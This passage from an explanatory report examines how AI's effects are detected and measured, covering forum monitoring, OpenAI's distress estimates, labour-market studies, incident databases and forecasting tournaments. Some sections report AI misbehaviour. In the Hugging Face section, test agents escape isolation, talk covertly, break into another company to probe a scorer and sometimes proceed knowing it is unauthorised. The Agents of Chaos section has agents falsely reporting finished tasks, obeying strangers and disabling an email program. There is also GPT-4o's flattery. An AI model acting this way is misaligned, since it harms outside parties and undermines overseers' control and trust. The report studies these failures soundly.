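Dai and colleagues then asked whether someone monitoring the forum could have noticed the change at the time. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because repeated checks eventually produce a false alarm. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The researchers used a test that keeps the overall risk below a chosen limit, here 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. They ran it on the posts in order and set it to raise an alarm when a theme became more than 5% more common than before.

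The earliest alarm for posts about therapy came on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. That episode brought the model's behaviour to wide public attention, but several people had noticed parts of the problem earlier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, and posts about therapy and attachment begin to rise |
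| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o discusses emotional reliance |
| 25 October 2024 | The Washington Post publishes an article on AI therapy |
| 29 October 2024 | The monitoring method would have raised its alarm |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish their four-week trial of emotional use |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the flattering update |
| May 2025 | Rolling Stone publishes the earliest report that Dai and colleagues know of about psychosis linked to ChatGPT |

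The six-month lead is therefore over the public alarm about GPT-4o, and newspapers were already writing about chatbots as therapists. OpenAI had also named the risk of emotional reliance before the monitoring method would have detected it. The company foresaw this kind of effect, but its handling of GPT-5 suggests that it underestimated how strongly users would feel. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking such attachments for "the past year or so".

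The test also benefited from hindsight. Dai and colleagues chose the therapy theme after they knew it had become important. An observer in 2024 would have had to choose among dozens of themes, and an alarm for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have sounded at about the same time. When the researchers used the themes identified in early 2023, no alarm sounded, because the therapy theme did not describe later posts well enough. The experiment shows that the information was publicly available, but not that someone would have recognised its importance.

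An early warning would still have been useful because OpenAI controlled the product. Even without proof that the attachment was harmful, the company could have surveyed the people who wrote such posts, checked its own logs or tested a less affectionate version on a small group.

### OpenAI's own estimates

Researchers cannot estimate from forum posts what share of all users are in difficulty, because most users never post. OpenAI has access to the conversations themselves, and in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) it estimated how many users showed signs of distress or emotional reliance in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so even a very small percentage represents many people.

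| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. People in crisis talk to whatever is available, and about 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, a researcher would need to know how the same people would have fared without it. Some might have called a friend or a doctor, and others might have talked to nobody.

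A weekly figure is also hard to turn into a yearly one. The yearly share of people showing suicidal signs would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week.

Small errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a program that detects all of them but also wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the other users would report 0.07%. More than a quarter of the people it flagged would show no such signs. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers considerably.

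How often a study finds attachment to AI also depends on how it defines attachment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, requires emotional dependence on the AI's responses or language that treats it as a partner in a relationship. A user who describes a trauma or feels understood on one occasion does not count. A researcher who counted every deeply personal conversation would report a far higher share from the same records.

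OpenAI chose the definitions, the week and when to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the count because the conversations are private. It published the estimates alongside claims that its newest model handled such conversations better. The estimates could still be accurate, and a company that wanted only good publicity might have published none. They rest on much better data than the forum posts, though anyone can check the posts. An independent team with access to a sample of conversations, with names removed, could apply its own definition and repeat the count every month to see whether the problem is growing, which a single estimate cannot show.

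### More code and longer weeks

Researchers who use records of work face a similar problem of choosing what to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. With increases of that size, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Part of the explanation may be that writing code is only one stage of making software. Suppose it takes 36% of the work on each release, and AI makes this stage 2.8 times as fast. The other 64%, which includes deciding what to build, checking the code and fixing what fails, takes as long as before. The total then falls to about 77% of what it was, and the same people can make 30% more releases. Counts of activity can also exaggerate what people achieve, for example if an assistant splits one change into several smaller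 ones, so a company that judged its programmers by activity would see a much larger gain than its customers did.

People do not necessarily work fewer hours when their work becomes faster. In *As AI's Power Grows, So Does Our Workday*, a column reprinted by Naked Capitalism, the economists Wei Jiang, Junyoung Park, Rachel Xiao and Shen Zhang describe their 2025 study of working hours. They used the American Time Use Survey from 2004 to 2023 and estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its description with the text of AI patents. People in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure worked an estimated 2.2 hours a week more than people in one at the 25th percentile.

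After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, people in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, such as computer systems analysts, worked about 3.15 hours a week more relative to people in less exposed ones, such as tyre builders. They spent less time on leisure, especially socialising and going out, but their time on television and video games hardly changed.

Jiang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that AI makes an hour of work more valuable, so employers may ask for more hours and workers may offer them. Wages in exposed occupations did rise, which is consistent with this. The second is that AI lets employers monitor staff more closely. In occupations with a lot of AI monitoring, hours increased after the pandemic for employees but not for the self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them. This is good evidence for the second cause, because a general change in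 the occupation should have affected both groups. In the same reprint, the blog's editor suggests a third cause, that people spend the extra time correcting AI's mistakes. She quotes a doctor who found serious errors in almost two thirds of his AI-written notes, but one doctor's experience cannot explain a national average.

The increase of 3.15 hours a week after ChatGPT's release is suspiciously large. The survey data end in 2023, when many people in exposed occupations had not yet used a chatbot at work. If a quarter of them had, and only those people worked longer, each would have had to work 12.6 extra hours a week to raise the average that much. Some other change after the pandemic probably accounts for part of the increase. Changes in who works in an occupation seem to have too small an effect to explain it. If 80 of 100 workers work 42 hours a week and the other 20, all beginners,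 work 36, losing 19% of the beginners raises the average by only about 0.2 hours.

In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and reported in 2025 that chatbots had made no significant difference to their hours or earnings. They knew which workers used chatbots, whereas Jiang and colleagues inferred exposure from job descriptions. Danish working conditions differ from American ones, so both results could be right, but the Danish study makes it harder to attribute the American increase to chatbots.

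### The gap in young workers' employment

Another dispute is whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In the first version of the study, a year earlier, the gap was 13%.

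Estimates like this usually use difference-in-differences, a method Jiang and colleagues also used in their comparison before and after ChatGPT. A researcher measures the gain or loss in a group exposed to some change, then subtracts the gain or loss in a less exposed group. The following figures are invented to give a gap of 19 points, with 2022 employment set at 100 for both groups.

| Young workers in | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
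|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 100 | 84 | −16 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 103 | +3 |

estimated effect = (84 − 100) − (103 − 100) = −19

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a growing economy. The result is the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without AI.

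Remote work is one reason to doubt the assumption. Many occupations exposed to AI consist of computer work that people can also do from home. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit nearby. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that young software engineers at one large company received more comments on their code when they worked near their teammates. After the pandemic, employers may therefore have decided that beginners were no longer worth hiring for remote jobs.

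Suppose remote work alone reduced young workers' employment in the exposed occupations by 12 points and did not affect other occupations. Without AI, employment in the exposed occupations would have been 100 + 3 − 12, or 91, so the true effect of AI is 84 − 91, or −7 points. The method still gives −19. The calculation contains no mistake, and adding millions more payroll records would not change the result.

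Researchers often look for an existing trend by repeating the calculation for an earlier period. If remote work had been reducing employment by 4 points a year since 2019, the same comparison between 2019 and 2022 would show a loss of 12 points before ChatGPT could have caused any. But if employers kept hiring beginners during the boom of 2021 and cut back only at the end of 2022, the earlier comparison would show no loss, and the later loss would coincide with ChatGPT's arrival.

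Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that older workers' employment held up much better than that of young workers in the same occupation. This fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But remote work would also harm beginners more than people who already know the job, so this comparison does not show which explanation is right either.

The payroll study contains evidence against some rival explanations. It compared occupations within the same firm, so a company that cut all its hiring when interest rates rose would not produce the gap. Its first version also reported that the pattern appeared outside computing and in jobs that people cannot do remotely. Remote work is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the 19%, since excluding remote jobs also removes many of the jobs that AI affects most, and the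 remaining ones may not be typical.

The payroll records also do not show which firms use AI. In 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger tried to identify these firms by looking for job advertisements for people to introduce generative AI. Among about 285,000 American firms, those that placed such advertisements later employed fewer junior workers than the others, mostly because they hired fewer rather than because they dismissed more. This comparison examines the effect of AI more directly, but firms that adopt AI early may also be the ones that moved furthest towards remote work. Separating the two causes would require records of when each firm began using AI and when it began remote work.

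## Case reports and incident records

A case report describes a single event in detail, so it can show how an effect came about, whereas payroll studies can detect a change across thousands of firms but not how it happened in any one of them. One well-documented case proves that an effect is possible and often reveals which test or safeguard missed it. It cannot show how often the effect occurs, because nobody knows how many similar occasions passed without trouble.

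### Expected and actual misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse the company had prepared for with the misuse it found. The company had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group covertly spreads misleading content, and about people using its programming model, Codex, to write malicious software. It designed its rules and detection methods around these dangers.

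The company later stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, including sending spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some of this misuse, and it had underestimated how common the rest would be. The second is the mistake about size that Singh and Kotasthane describe.

One early safeguard also addressed the wrong problem. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial with longer output showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which can draw attention to misleading content, might be the greater risk. OpenAI also limited how fast customers could send requests in order to curb spam, which had the small unintended benefit of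 helping customers control their spending.

OpenAI openly acknowledges these mistakes, but its account does not establish that spam was more common than influence operations. The company could only stop the misuse it detected, and pill advertisements sent to thousands of strangers are easier to notice than a government's covert influence operation. It also gave no figures for each kind of misuse.

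### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributed the problem to a combination of several changes.

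In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

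An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Let *m* be an answer's main score, *u* its score from user feedback, and *w* the weight on user feedback:

total score = (1 − *w*)·*m* + *w*·*u*

Suppose an honest answer has an *m* of 0.8 and a *u* of 0.6, and a flattering one has an *m* of 0.6 and a *u* of 0.9. The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.15, the flattering answer wins only if both changes are made, which brings *w* to 0.5.

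| Changes to the training | *w* | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Either one | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

A team that tested each change separately would approve both. OpenAI did test the combined update before release. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. It then gave the update to a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job is to talk to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery.

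The update did well in tests, but the testers had doubts about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor check on flattery, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed.

The company had foreseen this kind of effect. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, the principles it published for its models discouraged flattery, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But nobody had turned these concerns into a test that an update had to pass.

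The problem was much easier to control than to detect. By Sunday 27 April, feedback had made it clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the old version and ran ChatGPT on its own servers. Restoring the old model did not help people who had already acted on bad advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many had.

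OpenAI then added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small updates. Its most useful change was probably to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. Experienced testers may notice a problem that nobody has named, which a test for flattery would miss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents were supposed to have no internet access beyond a service that supplied software packages, and no contact with one another. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

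The agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

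The agents were mostly stuck on tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This comparison within a single case is fairly good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the behaviour.

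OpenAI had foreseen that agents might try to reach the internet, so it restricted their access. It had not expected agents on separate tasks to cooperate. The company believes this behaviour came from training in which agents were supposed to work together, which may make it another case of training for one purpose changing behaviour elsewhere.

The first explanations of the attack needed correction. OpenAI initially said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the main purpose was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not have thought they were cheating. The records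 published in August show that some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised and took part anyway, while others refused.

### Nine days to find the culprit

OpenAI's summary and OpenAI's longer technical report give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
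| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a breakdown, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
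| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, and three days after asking Hugging Face about its own data. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that had turned up in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

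OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It later paused reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the pause lasted two weeks and that the large run restarted on 28 August.

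OpenAI already had programs that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models and might have caught the agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors. There is better evidence for another safeguard, the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. When OpenAI gave these to models in a new test, the models became less likely to attack computer systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

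METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so many and so long that the team relied heavily on AI programs to read them, and METR describes these programs as often unreliable. METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. The inquiry concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover how OpenAI had responded, so outsiders have only the company's own account of why the earlier warnings had no effect.

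### Warning signs in hindsight

Once people know how something ended, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked them to judge how likely each possible outcome was as if they did not know. They still rated the outcome he had given them as more likely than did people who had not been told an outcome.

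Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge a decision. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to review accounts of patients' treatment. Some accounts had two versions that described the same care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Reviewers were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

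This makes it hard to judge the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI seems unsure how much blame to accept. Its summary says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". To decide between the two, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by a break-in. If a company has 200 such alerts a year and one of them precedes a break-in, staff who let the work continue every time will be right 199 times.

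However, being right most of the time is not enough if a rare mistake does great harm. With those numbers, staff should stop the test at every alert if a break-in would do more than 200 times as much harm as an interrupted test, even though they would nearly always find nothing serious.

The alert of 27 June was also more specific than an ordinary false alarm. Staff had already traced it to agents that were communicating in a way nobody had approved, and another team had seen the agents use the internet in late May. The alert was therefore a stronger warning than the GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was slightly off. The leaders who handled the breakdown in July did not realize how important the message board was, although others in the company had known about it for weeks. As with Allspaw's programmers, the effect surprised the people in charge more than the people closest to the work.

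### *Agents of Chaos*

OpenAI discovered its agents' cooperation by accident, but researchers can also deliberately look for failures that nobody has listed. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents for *Agents of Chaos* and asked twenty researchers to spend two weeks interacting with them and trying to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and files that served as its memory. The agents could run almost any command and rewrite their own instructions. They talked to their owners, other people and one another on the chat service Discord.

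The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information, wasted computing resources in endless loops and passed unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases they reported that they had finished a task when they had not. The study also describes five cases in which agents avoided failure, for example by refusing to help forge an email. The researchers chose which cases to describe, so eleven out of sixteen is not a failure rate. They were trying to prove that failures could happen, which often takes only one example.

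Several failures came from combining parts that each worked as intended. In one case, during a conflict over keeping some information confidential, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email program instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. The email program had worked, the model had tried to protect the secret, and the owner had deliberately given the agent broad powers over its computer. Testing each part separately would have found nothing wrong. A model that tries to be helpful and a chat channel open to several people can also each be harmless, but together they let a stranger give orders to someone else's agent.

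An opinion article in Mint connects these failures to Perrow's theory of accidents and says that nobody predicted them. That is true of some details, but some of the cases are new examples of known dangers. The researchers deliberately tried impersonation, manipulation and ways to exhaust an agent's resources, which are all familiar kinds of attack.

The set-up also makes it hard to say how often such failures would occur elsewhere. The software was unreliable, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions. A better product might avoid some of the failures, but it would also act more often without a person watching and would probably have many more than six agents. The study also did not test the same model without email or memory, so its results don't show how much each addition contributed.

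### Counting incidents

Several organisations collect cases like these to look for patterns. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and records harms and near harms, mostly from press reports. It added 148 entries between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). One of the new entries resembles the email case in *Agents of Chaos*. An agent running on the same software, OpenClaw, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta after she told it to stop.

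The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that finds cases in news articles. In September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two totals are not comparable, because the OECD also counts events that might lead to harm. One of its entries that month was a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI.

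The AI Incident Database gained 148 new entries in three months, up 36% from the 109 Atherton counted in the previous three. But an entry's date is not the date editors added it, and only about a third of the first 122 new entries describe events from May, June or July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Reports about its election had led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

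Even a complete search of the press would not give a rate. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = *U* × *h* × *r*

Here *U* is the number of times people use AI, *h* is the share of uses that cause harm, and *r* is the share of harms that lead to a report. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, took a 50% annual rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. Reports would also rise by 50% if *U* tripled, *h* halved and *r* stayed the same. Total harm would then grow even though each use was less likely to cause it.

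The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. This does not solve the problem because, as with the posts on the ChatGPT forum, the share also depends on how much else is in the total. More articles about AI companies' profits would lower it without making anyone safer.

The press also reports some kinds of harm more than others. The largest groups in Atherton's batch were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence, with 25. None of his ten groups covers the gradual loss of a skill. Pupils who learn less mathematics with a chatbot have no accident to report, and those in the Turkish trial did not know they had learned less. Someone who relied on incident databases would miss this effect.

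Hindsight affects the entries too, because the people who describe an incident already know the result. Products enter the database because something went wrong, so it contains few cases in which someone took the same risk and nothing happened. A reader therefore can't tell which warning signs distinguish dangerous products from safe ones. Totals for past years can also change as editors add older cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. MIT's charts of the database's incidents by severity don't fill these gaps, because a language model assigns the ratings from the same reports.

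### What medicine does with similar reports

Drug regulators face many of the same difficulties. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, several countries asked doctors to report suspected side effects. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a typical reporting system missed about 94% of side effects. Publicity can also cause a sudden rise in reports of a side effect that has not become more common.

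Regulators therefore use the reports to find possible dangers and rely on other studies to measure them. One method compares the share of reports that mention a particular problem. Suppose that 20 of 400 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 200 of 20,000 reports about all other drugs:

reporting ratio = (20/400) / (200/20,000) = 5

Reports about the drug mention liver damage five times as often as reports about other drugs do. This comparison does not require knowing how many patients take the drug, and it still works if doctors report only a small share of side effects, as long as they are equally likely to report liver damage with every drug. The result gives the regulator a reason to examine prescription records or order a study, but it does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver damage by five.

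AI databases could use the same method, but their reports are less suitable. A tablet has a fixed composition and usually a known dose, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The person harmed may not know which version was involved, or that a program was involved at all. Drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, while the laws requiring AI developers to report incidents are newer and narrower. Regulators can also estimate from sales how many people took a drug. AI companies have equally good records of use but rarely publish them in enough detail.

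A suspected cause can be easier to confirm in AI than in medicine. A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and see whether the patient recovers, but will seldom risk giving it again to make sure. A developer can safely repeat a test if it is properly isolated. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face attack to test the effect of ChatGPT's ordinary instructions.

Outsiders usually cannot repeat such tests because they lack the model and the records. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log all incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. A complete log would also include the alerts that revealed no incident, which nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

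## Predictions checked against outcomes

A forecast written down beforehand is free of the hindsight that distorts incident records. But researchers can only check forecasts of effects that somebody thought of, and the evidence on how well people anticipate effects when asked is not encouraging.

### What AI researchers named in 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers in *AI Ethics Statements*. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of the papers effectively declined to give one, often by writing "not applicable", which the conference allowed for very theoretical or general work. The share was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social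 aspects of machine learning.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) counts the kinds of impact that researchers mentioned in a random sample of 300 statements.

| Kind of impact | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
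| Use of the method on other problems | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Ease of interpreting the system | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Many of these are technical virtues, and researchers who claimed greater efficiency often did not say whom it would help. None of the categories covers people who lose a skill, become attached to a chatbot or start to write alike. Some statements described only benefits. Others praised the work at length and ended with a short warning, for example that any method of this type might have military uses. Only about 10% mentioned when an effect might occur, and most of those only distinguished immediate effects from later ones.

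Researchers who said they saw no consequences for society often gave no reason. Others explained that their work was theoretical, or that it only improved on something people could already do. Either reason can be true of a single paper and still mislead, because a large change in what AI can do may consist of many small improvements, none of which seemed to need a warning.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It listed spam and fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses, two and a half years before ChatGPT. But OpenAI prepared mainly for influence operations and was surprised by how much other misuse it found. The list was good, but it did not rank the dangers by how common they would be.

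Researchers could probably have foreseen more than their statements show. The conference announced the requirement when many projects were nearly finished, and said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. In a survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most had spent less than two hours on their statements.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In *MLE Agents* (2026), the researchers answer "no" when the checklist asks whether they discuss both positive and negative impacts. They then name several risks that the paper does not discuss in detail, including unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on users. A reader who skips the checklist won't learn of these risks. The review *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the NeurIPS checklist for this reason and argues that it makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

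### Why researchers rarely look ahead

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American institutions. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and nine worked mainly on AI. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already seen such consequences from their own. Yet none looked for them unprompted. Ten said they spent too little time on the question, and four said they spent none.

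The researchers mostly thought about consequences when a form, such as a grant application, required it. Several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems. But these boards protect study participants, and the American rules that govern them specifically exclude a project's wider effects on society from review. Others thought that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would bother to misuse an academic prototype. One researcher's team had expected few people to try its online demonstration. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and she spent nights repairing it.

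Interviews with twenty people, chosen for their variety, cannot establish how common these attitudes are, and interviewees may exaggerate how much they care about ethics. The interviews are better evidence about why foresight fails. One researcher changed topic after strangers on Reddit pointed out something she had not considered, and a student's supervisor rejected an idea because he could already see harmful uses for it. In both cases, someone foresaw the problem as soon as they looked. Emergent misalignment was a different kind of failure because it surprised even specialists.

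### Calibration and the Brier score

Nobody can mark an impact statement right or wrong if it gives no probability and no date. People can score a forecast that gives an event, for example, a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a calibrated forecast isn't always useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

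The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. If *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who says 30% every day averages 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest averages 0.09.

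If a forecaster gives an event a 2.3% chance and it happens, the score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. This score alone does not prove that the forecaster is badly calibrated, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. The score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, but the difference between a 2.3% and a 0.1% risk of disaster might matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to pay for a safeguard.

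### Forecasts of AI progress

The 2.3% figure comes from a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025 the institute could check the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions.

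The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
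| The best score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Anyone who had said 50% each time would have scored better than both. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones.

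Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. They were much more accurate than educated members of the public, and the median of their forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how likely people thought a global catastrophe was, so the tournament does little to help decide whose long-term warnings to believe.

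The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

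In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, nine days before the survey ended, so a model that could exceed the median forecast for 2026 was already on sale.

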